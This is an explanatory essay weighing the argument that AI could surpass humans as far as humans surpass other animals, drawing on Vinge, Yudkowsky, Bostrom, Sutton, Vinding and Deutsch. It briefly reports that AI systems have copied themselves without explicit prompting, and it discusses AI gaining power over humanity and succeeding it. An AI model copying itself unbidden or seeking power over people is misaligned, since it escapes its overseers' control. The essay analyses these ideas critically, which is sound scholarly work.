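# Would AI Surpass Humans as Far as Humans Surpass Other Animals? The Argument from Evolutionary Transitions

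## The question and the ideas it rests on

The argument from evolutionary transitions concerns how far artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass humans. For nearly four billion years, natural selection shaped every complex living thing on Earth. Then one lineage of apes acquired language and culture, and within a very short time by evolutionary standards, its members were farming, writing books and determining, often unintentionally, which other species survived. Some writers think AI is the next step in this series, and that AI systems will one day surpass people roughly as far as people now surpass chimpanzees.

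The comparison is an old one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was already predicting a future as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals" when Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its best-known form. It is easier to judge once someone writes out the steps:

1. Natural selection made the animals and their abilities.
2. A faster process, human thought and culture, then put humans far above the other animals.
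3. AI development is, or will become, another new process, and a faster one again.
4. New processes of this kind open gaps of similar size.
5. So AI will stand to humans as humans stand to other animals.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is true in some sense, but which sense matters a good deal. Premise 3 joins very different alternatives with an "or". The argument depends most on premise 4, which generalises from one case that everybody accepts, the human one.

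The argument also jumps from premise 4 to the conclusion. Premises 1 to 4 are about processes, while the conclusion is about what those processes produce. A faster process may still produce the same things, as when a factory makes the same bicycles ten times as fast. A defender of the argument can answer that evolution and culture are unlike factories because each round builds on the last, so a faster process gets further in the same time. That is fair, but it assumes there is a lot further to get.

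The words "far above" can suggest that evolution is a ladder with humans on the top rung. Biologists distrust that picture, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes talk of a linear "ascent" from lower to higher as non-Darwinian. The argument depends only on the claim that humans can do a great many things that no other animal can.

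### Variation, inheritance and selection

Natural selection acts on what biologists call a Darwinian population, one whose members vary, reproduce, and pass on traits that affect how well they reproduce. For example, suppose a patient carries a million bacteria, and a hundred of them happen to have a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. (These numbers are invented.) Each dose kills 99% of the unprotected cells and none of the protected ones. Between doses the survivors divide until there are a million again, and daughter cells inherit their mother's gene.

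Each dose therefore multiplies the ratio of protected to unprotected cells by 100. Before treatment, about one cell in 10,000 has the gene. The first dose raises that to about one in 100, the second to about half, and the third to about 99 in 100. The drug has stopped working, although nobody designed the resistance and no bacterium learned anything.

This stops if any one ingredient is missing. If all the cells were alike, none would be more likely than the others to survive the drug. If daughter cells did not resemble their mothers, each dose would kill the same share of cells as the one before. If the gene gave no protection, its frequency would change only by chance.

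Anything that varies, gets copied and affects its own chances of being copied can evolve, whether or not it has DNA. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, take this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described evolution as an algorithm that does not depend on the material it runs on. Programmers can run it inside a computer. So we can ask whether culture or AI evolves without assuming that either is alive. In this broad sense, evolution is any process that generates variants, keeps some and builds on them.

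### How cultural change differs from genetic change

Borg and colleagues use a minimal definition of culture: information that individuals pass on through social learning. One of their examples is cassava, a root that contains cyanide-producing compounds. Communities that depend on it have developed ritualised ways of preparing it that remove the poison, even though the people who follow them don't understand how they work. Recipes vary, people copy them, and some do better than others, so recipes undergo variation, inheritance and selection, as genes do.

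The most obvious difference between genetic and cultural evolution is speed. A new gene can't spread until its carrier has offspring, but a cook who improves a recipe in the morning can teach it to the neighbours that afternoon, and they can combine it with something of their own the next day. Borg and colleagues add that a child gets its genes from two parents at most but can learn from any number of people, including unrelated people its own age. A cultural trait can also die out while everyone who once had it is still alive.

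Variation in culture is also partly directed. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, so the bacteria in the example above did not produce the protective gene in anticipation of a drug. People often change a method because they want it to work better, and they can reject bad ideas by thinking about them, without anyone having to die from them. However, Borg and colleagues count copying errors and the recombination of existing traits as sources of cultural variation alongside deliberate invention, and the cassava case suggests that a useful technique can emerge with very little understanding behind it.

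Biologists call the inheritance of learned traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Genes do not transmit what an animal learns in its lifetime. Its young may learn some of it by watching, but that is already culture. Cultural inheritance passes on the learned trait itself, so each generation can start where the last one stopped. This produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and techniques that people have improved over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

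AI development has all of these features, some in a stronger form. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey points out that developers repeatedly retrain and update today's large language models, so a system retains acquired improvements without having offspring. He calls this "persistence without descent" and likens it to Lamarckian inheritance. Engineers generate variants, keep the ones that perform well and build on them, which is enough to make AI development an evolutionary process in the broad sense.

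That may not be enough to make it a *new* one. Engineers have improved aircraft in much the same way for over a century, and most people would call that culture. Something more would have to be true for premise 3 to hold in the sense the argument needs. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces the next AI systems, with humans doing less and less of the work. The other is that AI systems become a Darwinian population themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, think this may happen soon. By evolvable AI they mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

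The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be dangerous, but he thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". So even on their account, the Darwinian version of premise 3 is a forecast of what AI "will become", and anyone who says that AI already *is* a new process must mean this in another sense.

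### Two senses of "transition"

Writers who compare AI with the major steps in evolution often call it a "transition", a word that can refer to two different ideas. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (who now writes on evolvable AI) introduced the term "major transition" in 1995 for changes in how evolution stores and passes on information, from the first chromosomes to human language. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, such a change alters what can evolve afterwards. For example, organisms with chromosomes could build up networks of genes that could not have formed among independent replicators.

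Later biologists often use a narrower idea, the transition in individuality, in which independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, free-living cells became parts of multicellular bodies, and some insects became parts of colonies. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) note that "major transition" now covers both new inheritance systems and new levels of individuality, which often but not always occur together.

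An experiment with bacteria shows that a new individual needs to be able to do very little. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red-glowing and green-glowing cells of the same species, so that each well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mixture, took two samples from each to start 60 new wells, and discarded the rest. In a second set, they picked the 30 wells at random. After 35 rounds, green had taken over every well in the random set because green cells grow slightly faster. The wells in the other set were still yellow because selection among whole communities had overridden selection among cells.

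The wells had "offspring" there only because the experimenters handled the reproduction. Rainey expects that with enough rounds the red and green cells would evolve ways of holding together by themselves, and the mixture would then be on its way to becoming a new individual. It would still be a smear of bacteria, distinguished only by its yellow color. A new kind of individual therefore need not be more capable than the old kind in any way relevant to the question about AI.

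A species can also become much more capable without going through an evolutionary transition. Language made humans enormously more capable, but people still have children in separate families. Rainey lists language, along with tools and cultural practices, among the things that reshaped human evolution without producing a new evolutionary individual.

Confusing these ideas leads to mistakes in both directions. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter on the long history of intelligence, describes the emergence of AI as a major evolutionary transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's sense. Even if that is correct, it doesn't follow that AI will surpass humans as far as humans surpass other apes, because neither definition sets the size of any gap. Conversely, showing that AI systems do not reproduce, and so form no new individuals, gives no reason to think that they will stay less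 capable than people.

### Three meanings of "capability gap"

A capability gap is a difference in what two kinds of agent can do. That can mean a difference in individual cognition (what one brain or system can work out by itself), accumulated knowledge (the facts and methods an agent can draw on), or control over the world.

Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that early humans presumably had roughly the same potential as people today to learn modern language, science and mathematics, and lacked only a surrounding culture that could teach them. If so, individual cognition has barely changed since then. Humanity's knowledge and control, however, have grown vastly. Humans now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, while their ancestors at first had little beyond what they could digest.

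Control does not even require intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the work on evolvable AI, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates and exploits mammals.

People who use the chimpanzee comparison tend to slide between these meanings. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* sets out the usual version in order to question it: humans are like chimps but "substantially smarter", and humans control the future of life on Earth. This version goes from cognition to control without mentioning whatever connects them (language, teaching, cooperation, a very long run of accumulated inventions).

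This matters for premise 2 because, if culture is what let humans surpass other animals, the gap is mostly one of knowledge and control. Premise 4 then gives grounds for expecting another gap of that kind. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting minds that people could no more understand than a chimpanzee can understand a parliament. That stronger conclusion needs a separate argument, for instance from the fact that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. The two arguments are not fully independent, though, because culture probably affected brain size too. Borg and colleagues mention the idea that fire and cooking helped select for larger brains and smaller guts.

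### Four positions

Vinge and the writers who follow him accept all five premises and expect AI to surpass humans as far as humans surpass other animals.

Vinding accepts that culture raised humans far above chimpanzees but rejects premise 4. He thinks the human leap was a zero-to-one difference, a step from lacking an ability to having it, and that such a step can happen only once.

Müller and colleagues accept premise 3 in its most literal form, as a forecast that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection. They need not take a position on premise 4, because they think a replicator can be dangerous to people without being more intelligent than humans.

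On the remaining view, AI is part of human evolution and culture. Its supporters reject the assumption in premises 3 and 5 that AI is a separate thing that could surpass humans. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that humans and AI could come to function as one integrated individual, with selection acting on the pair.

Someone could hold more than one of these four views. They could agree with Vinding that a second leap like the human one is impossible and still agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that self-copying software would evolve in ways that hurt people. Someone who believes in the large gap could also doubt that AI systems will ever reproduce, and base that belief entirely on recursive self-improvement.

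## The case that AI will open a gap as large

### Faster trials

Vinge expects a second gap like the one between humans and other animals because computers could test ideas much faster than people can. Animals can solve problems and even invent things, but he thinks they often do so no faster than natural selection can. Thicker fur takes many generations to spread through a species, whereas a person can imagine a heavy coat, realise that nobody could run in it, and imagine a lighter one within a minute. Vinge thinks these mental "what-if's" solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.

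He adds a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". On this argument, the speed-up repeats, because each generation of machines shortens the wait for the next.

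But speed alone can't make machines differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, as Vinge acknowledges. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. So he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. His prediction depends on strong superhumanity, but his comparison with natural selection covers only speed, so it doesn't explain why machines would think better as well as faster.

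Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. Hardware kept improving, so that obstacle didn't appear. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period hasn't ended.

### An optimizer that rewrites itself

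In his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, now on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he expects thinking to improve. He describes natural selection and human thought as optimization processes, which hit small targets in a huge space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce something that drives, so both a working car and a working cat take a lot of optimization to produce.

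Yudkowsky then distinguishes the object level, whatever an optimization process produces, from the meta level, the process itself. Before humans existed, the object level included cats and butterflies, and the meta level consisted of mutation, recombination and selection. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it. He attributes this to the fact that cats are the result of billions of years of optimization, while natural selection began by accident and almost nothing has optimized it since.

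Brains are optimizers too, but Yudkowsky thinks animal brains had little effect on the world until recently. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a hive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains can produce an enormous range of things, and language and writing let the results accumulate. Over millions of years, natural selection has also made the brain a much better optimizer than natural selection itself. A programmer, for example, can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

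An AI that fully understood its own design could rewrite all of itself, including the parts that do the rewriting. Yudkowsky thinks that would break with the entire past since the first replicator, because the products of an optimization process have rarely changed the process itself. He allows a few exceptions in biology, such as cells, DNA and sexual recombination, and observes that biologists organise the history of life around them. Writing and science have improved human thinking in a similar way, but without changing the brain's structure. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, didn't acquire a brain that followed it. Discoveries have led to more discoveries, but the brains making them have stayed roughly as they were when farming began.

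This explains how machines could get better and not just faster, but it doesn't show that they would get *much* better. Suppose a system improves itself, and each improvement enables another that is k times as large. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than a hundred times as large as the first. Yudkowsky accepts that a weak AI would make no progress, like a chimpanzee trying to redesign its own brain, and he calls his comparison with Earth's history "mere analogic reasoning".

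Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered how large k might be. He illustrated it with the first nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi tested in Chicago in 1942. In the pile, k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down. If k had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have levelled off.

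For AI, a k below 1 could mean that each step up in ability takes exponentially more work than the last. Then w units of work produce only log(w) units of ability. A thousand units of work produce about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and if the system puts those 6.9 back into the work, its total ability is still about 6.9. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth in the world economy, and if k is well above 1, there is an explosion. To choose between these outcomes, he needs evidence of how quickly intelligence becomes harder to improve, and his main example is the evolution of the human brain.

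### The evidence from human ancestors

Yudkowsky estimates that the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though other estimates are closer to three. Hominids, the line that led to humans after it split from the chimpanzee line, took roughly five million years to reach that size. If each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more brain, we might expect brain size to have increased something like a hundredfold. Yudkowsky infers that most of the improvement came from better "algorithms", or ways of processing information. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

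He infers more from the fact that brains grew at all. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking is of little use, brains should shrink, and the saved energy should go to, say, the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew as they improved. So extra brain tissue must have kept providing extra thinking, and extra thinking must have kept improving survival or reproduction. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it overall.

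Yudkowsky also argues from the timing of human evolution. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each improvement were much harder than the one before, we would expect the second step to have taken longer. He anticipates the objection that these are just three names for fossils and nobody has measured how much intelligence improved between them. He answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat anatomy all seem to have progressed at a steady or slightly rising rate, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

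Even with a steady rate, returns could have been falling if selection for intelligence was getting stronger. It quite likely was, since the more hominids did with their brains, the more they competed on intelligence. If the last two million years contained a thousand times as much selection on brains as the period before, each unit of selection might have achieved very little.

Yudkowsky replies with an argument from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fitness of 1 + s, compared with a population average of 1, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about 87,500 generations. Only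 a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, and many mutations are useful only after earlier ones have spread. So evolution would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had become very small.

However, that calculation gives a minimum for each mutation's *reproductive* benefit, while the argument about AI depends on how much each mutation improved thinking. If hominids preferred to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a very slight improvement in thinking could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that a machine working on a scientific problem would get no such large reward for being slightly ahead. He still thinks it takes a "baroque" reading of the evolutionary record to find diminishing returns in it.

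He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far surpassed all the others. But humans did have close competitors, which weakens the comparison. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and they lived recently enough to interbreed with modern humans.

Another worry is that people can only ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve if they live on a planet where it did. Yudkowsky answers by imagining lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. Among the lucky few who succeed, a ten-hour lock and a hundred-hour lock will have taken about the same time, so the times at which the locks open are spread fairly evenly over the five hours. If the evolution of intelligence included several very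 improbable steps, we should likewise expect them to be spread across the whole history of life. The change from *Australopithecus* to humans took only a few million years, which is too short for it to be one of these steps, so it was probably about as easy as it looks.

Yudkowsky argues that natural selection applied roughly constant pressure from outside, and intelligence rose roughly steadily. An AI improving itself would apply more pressure as it became more intelligent, so its progress along the same curve should accelerate. He expects that a system will either get stuck because it can't improve itself significantly or advance rapidly because it can, with few cases in between.

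### Where the hominid argument could fail

The argument assumes that what was easy for natural selection will be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky defends this with the example of the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because few of the halfway stages are useful, whereas an engineer can imagine a finished wheel and work towards it. He also describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake that is mostly chimpanzee. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level.

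But he adds that a machine might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without resembling one, just as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. Today's systems learned largely from human writing, so their mix of abilities differs from a hominid's. They can be very strong at mathematics and still have a worse long-term memory than an early hominid. The time evolution took to get from one hominid to the next is therefore weak evidence about how hard the remaining steps are for AI.

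Human brains have also stopped growing, which may be a sign of diminishing returns. Difficult births might explain this, since a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. Perhaps better thinking stopped leading to more children (John von Neumann, his standard example of a genius, had only one), which would have no bearing on AI. Or perhaps larger brains stopped improving thinking much, in which case returns were already falling at the human level, from which AI has to continue. Yudkowsky can't tell which explanation is right, and brain sizes alone aren't enough to decide.

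Whether progress counts as "steady" also depends on the units. A child who learns to count to 10, then 100, then 1,000 is speeding up if we measure the numbers added (90, then 900), but progressing steadily if we measure the factor of improvement (ten each time). Nobody has a unit of intelligence that covers *Australopithecus*, humans and machines, so we can't use fossils to settle whether returns were rising, constant or falling, though they support the weaker claim that returns didn't collapse before the human level.

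The human advantage may also depend less on better brains than the argument requires. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself: people reached the Moon partly because they are numerous and can share what they know, and a species may be able to make that leap only once. He replies that humans are too young a species to be most of the way past every important threshold. For instance, AIs could copy a skill directly from one mind to another, which humans can't do. This is a judgement about what is likely, and Vinding makes the opposite one.

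### Gorillas and thresholds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison with apes to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He gives a short version of the hominid argument in the first chapter, saying that fairly minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain greatly increased cognitive ability, which let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture.

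Bostrom uses gorillas to make his argument about power. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, wrote when announcing his book that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humankind would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. Chimpanzees also have very little say in what happens to them, even though, as Bostrom notes in a 2015 talk transcribed by Digitalcast, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound.

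This comparison is about control, which doesn't require any particular gap in individual cognition. A single unarmed person in a forest has little power over a gorilla. Humans decide what happens to gorillas because there are billions of humans, with guns, chainsaws and governments. AI systems could gain similar control over humans by being moderately more capable than them and very numerous, but a brilliant system that controlled nothing would not change humans' position.

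In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a newer version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no special "engineering" module. The brains of human ancestors gradually got slightly bigger and slightly better, and this was enough to open an enormous gap. They compare this to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently just below and just above k = 1, the point at which each fission causes one more on average. They think small changes can probably have similarly large effects in AI.

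In 2013 Yudkowsky relied mainly on steady returns. A threshold better explains how humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees with such similar brains, but it also makes premise 4 harder to defend. If humans are ahead because they crossed a threshold, AI would have to cross another, higher threshold to get ahead of humans in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what the human threshold was, or how close AI is to one.

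Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a sudden jump in ability. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares put OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, model size quadrupled five times in about four years. GPT-4 could do far more than GPT-2, but no single quadrupling opened a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several abilities may each have to become good enough before they combine. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because they can explain any model's failure to jump by saying that one of the abilities isn't good enough yet. Their wider case depends only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people, with or without a jump.

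### From replication to design

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), holds a more cheerful form of the view. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the universe is going through a major transition from replication to design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies without understanding them. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton says the makers of a designed intelligence do understand it, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. He says AIs will eventually design other AIs, and replication may drop out. He ranks the move to design with the appearance of stars, planets and life as one of the four great stages of the universe.

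Design is a better reason than speed to call AI a new process, because a designer can make something that would not have arisen through a series of slightly altered copies. But design by people is part of ordinary culture, so the new element must be recursive self-improvement. This brings Sutton's view close to Yudkowsky's idea of an optimizer that rewrites itself.

It is also doubtful that people design today's AI in Sutton's sense. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can't predict a new system's specific capabilities before running it, and Patel raised a similar doubt in the interview. Engineers design the training procedure, but they only partly understand the workings of the system it produces.

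Sutton also gives a four-part argument that AI will succeed humans. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, so there is no consensus on how to run the world. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he made the same points in a speech that month. The abstract of his 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, describes AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step".

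These four steps don't establish how large the gap would be. AI only somewhat more intelligent than people could satisfy all of them, and Sutton counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors. He also expects slower progress than Vinge. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he thinks superintelligent agents will take several decades, and longer if they are to design things without prompting.

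### When a faster search opens a large gap

In all these versions, AI searches for better designs, ideas or plans more effectively than people can. Whether that puts it far ahead depends on how much people have left to find. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so even a computer that examines a billion positions a second can't beat a careful child. People had much more left to find in chess. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second. That is less than a millionth of Yudkowsky's crude estimate for a human brain.

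Yudkowsky thinks science and engineering are more like chess. Human brains evolved largely for dealing with other humans, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the best possible design for inventing computers. Bostrom made a related point in 2014, quoted by Stafforini, that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because they filled that niche by getting there first. This is a good reason to think that better minds are possible, but a much weaker reason to think they could do vastly more, since that also depends on how many useful things physics allows and how many of them people would have found anyway.

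Steps other than thinking, such as growing cells, building equipment and waiting for results, can also delay the search. If thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time, and a machine thinks s times as fast as a person, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. If it takes 90% of the time, thinking a thousand times as fast makes the project about ten times as fast.

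Yudkowsky accepts that some fields are like this. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But he points out that theoretical mathematics needs hardly any equipment, and that many laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers are the scarcer resource there. An intelligent agent would also work on whatever was slowing it down. Even so, he allows that building new instruments takes longer than writing new code, and that this could prevent a very sudden explosion.

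Vinge's "what-if's" have the same problem. A mind can replace real trials with imagined ones only where it already has a good model of the world, and it often needs real trials to get one. People can predict how well a coat would work by imagining it because they already know about cold, weight and running, but they can't discover all the side effects of a new drug this way because they don't know enough about the human body.

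Yudkowsky's favourite example of a shortcut was protein structure prediction, working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. He suggested in 2013 that if thinking alone could solve this, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) was likely to follow very soon. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since largely solved the problem for single proteins, after learning from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but the nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold is a specialised program, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence that could also design new proteins and plan what to do with them. Still, biologists who can now get a protein's shape in minutes have to test drugs aimed at it in the laboratory, at the usual pace.

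## The case that the human leap cannot be repeated

### Two steps that happen only once

A faster search opens a large gap only if there is a lot left to find, and Vinding thinks humans have already made the biggest finds. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains and do better on many tasks, but he doubts that raw ability explains the whole difference, since chimpanzees have better working memory and can beat people at some maze games. He points instead to three traits of human minds that chimpanzees lack: people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their groups.

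Over thousands of years, these traits led to symbolic language and cumulative technology, two abilities that chimpanzees don't have at all. Symbolic language lets people represent complex concepts and keep developing them, so any educated person can learn something about the history of life or the physical limits on space travel, while no chimpanzee can. Technology is cumulative because people keep improving what their ancestors invented. Many animals use sticks and stones, and some shape simple tools, but only humans build on earlier inventions in this way.

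Language helped people improve their tools, and tools such as books, telescopes and particle accelerators in turn helped them improve their theories. Vinding describes this as recursive self-improvement in networks of people. He says it happened between the time of early humans and today, long after the human and chimpanzee lines split. He therefore thinks that anyone who credits the whole gap between humans and other animals to better brains will expect too much from a better "brain" in a single machine.

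Vinding says the leap can't be repeated because a species can go from no physics to physics only once. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer being could only make those predictions slightly better. Biologists already know that species evolve by natural selection, and nobody can discover that a second time. He accepts that people or machines will improve on today's theories and tools, perhaps significantly, but he calls these gains "merely quantitative" and doesn't think they require a new species.

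It isn't clear, though, where his first step ends. He describes it as including the whole change from no external memory to today's libraries, and all the growth in energy use since people relied on digestion alone. But the first campfire was enough to start energy use outside the body, and nearly all the growth since then came from the kind of improvement he calls quantitative. If those improvements count as part of the human leap, more of them could add up to another leap as large. If they don't, the leap consisted only of the first words and the first fires, which is much too little to explain why humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees.

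Vinding's best reply is that the most important discoveries come first, so later ones add less. That is plausible for predicting the planets' motions, which astronomers could already do very well in 1900. The best-known error, in Mercury's orbit, was about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein's general relativity removed this tiny error, but within fifty years other new physics had led to nuclear weapons and the transistor. So a science can already have excellent predictions in one area and still have discoveries ahead that transform what people can do.

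### What a goldfish lacks

Part of Vinding's case comes from an older dispute about whether people could understand superhuman minds. Vinge wrote that an "opaque wall" hides the future beyond such minds, and that they might be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a collection of responses, *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Hanson and others, 1998). He argued that whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. He rejected the idea that minds form a scale on which each creature is unable to understand anything far above it.

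A goldfish can't begin to understand people because it can't think abstractly. Hanson thinks language gave humans that ability. He points out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans are already general in this sense. Even if the best account of some future mind needed new concepts, he sees little reason to think nobody could explain them to us. One person can understand only so much complexity, but groups already run systems that no single member understands.

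Hanson doesn't claim that people could predict in detail what such minds would do. He expects the view to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it does with any distant future. In an email that summer, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), he suggested using existing concepts to imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and asking which kinds people would want to build and which would spread. He added that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation, which suggests how much this argument depends on intuition.

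The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, says he could predict some things about even a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use all the star's energy. He could calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. He could also predict delays in a network of such computers, because no signal travels faster than light. If two of them were as far apart as the Sun and its nearest neighbouring star, each would wait more than eight years for the other to answer a question. Because their resources would be finite, he would also expect patterns of information inside them to compete, and some to become parasites.

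A chimpanzee can't work out anything comparable about a human government. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with George Dvorsky, Naam says he is certain that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, though much harder to build than enthusiasts believe.

But these predictions leave out almost everything we would want to know about a Matrioshka brain. We could know its energy budget and still know almost nothing about its thoughts. The computer scientist Hal Finney made a similar point about insects in *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?* (1998). A butterfly flees from large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies, so its simple model of humans is partly correct. Lice and cockroaches thrive by living with people. Finney concluded that we might correctly predict some of what a superhuman mind does without coming close to understanding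 it.

Hanson can reply that people, unlike butterflies, can improve their models. A butterfly will never learn why someone is holding a net, whereas a person who notices a gap in a theory can investigate it or ask for an explanation. This difference is real, but it shows only that people could learn more about a superhuman mind, not that they could learn enough to follow its reasoning.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

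The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, reproduces the central passages.

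Deutsch replies that this could mean two things. One is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, in which case people can make up the difference with computers, as they long did with pencil and paper. The other is that some things are beyond human understanding however much help people get. Deutsch says this amounts to claiming that the world isn't explicable, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural.

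The first half of Deutsch's reply rests on the result that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with enough memory can therefore do whatever a supercomputer does, only more slowly. He thinks human brains are also universal, so a superhuman AI could differ from people in speed and memory but not in what it could compute.

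A difference in speed can still be enormous. If a machine carries out a million billion steps a second, a person working with pencil and paper at one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its work. A computer could do the steps instead, but then the person would have the answer and might not understand it. One commenter on the post imagines explaining semiconductor physics to himself as a small child. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would have had no idea why.

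A universal computer also can't necessarily explain everything. The old laptop is a universal computer, and it doesn't understand anything. Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, so he needs the second half of his reply to show that people can explain everything. But something that no *human* can explain may still have an explanation. By Deutsch's reasoning, a chimpanzee could conclude that quantum theory must be supernatural if chimpanzees can't explain it.

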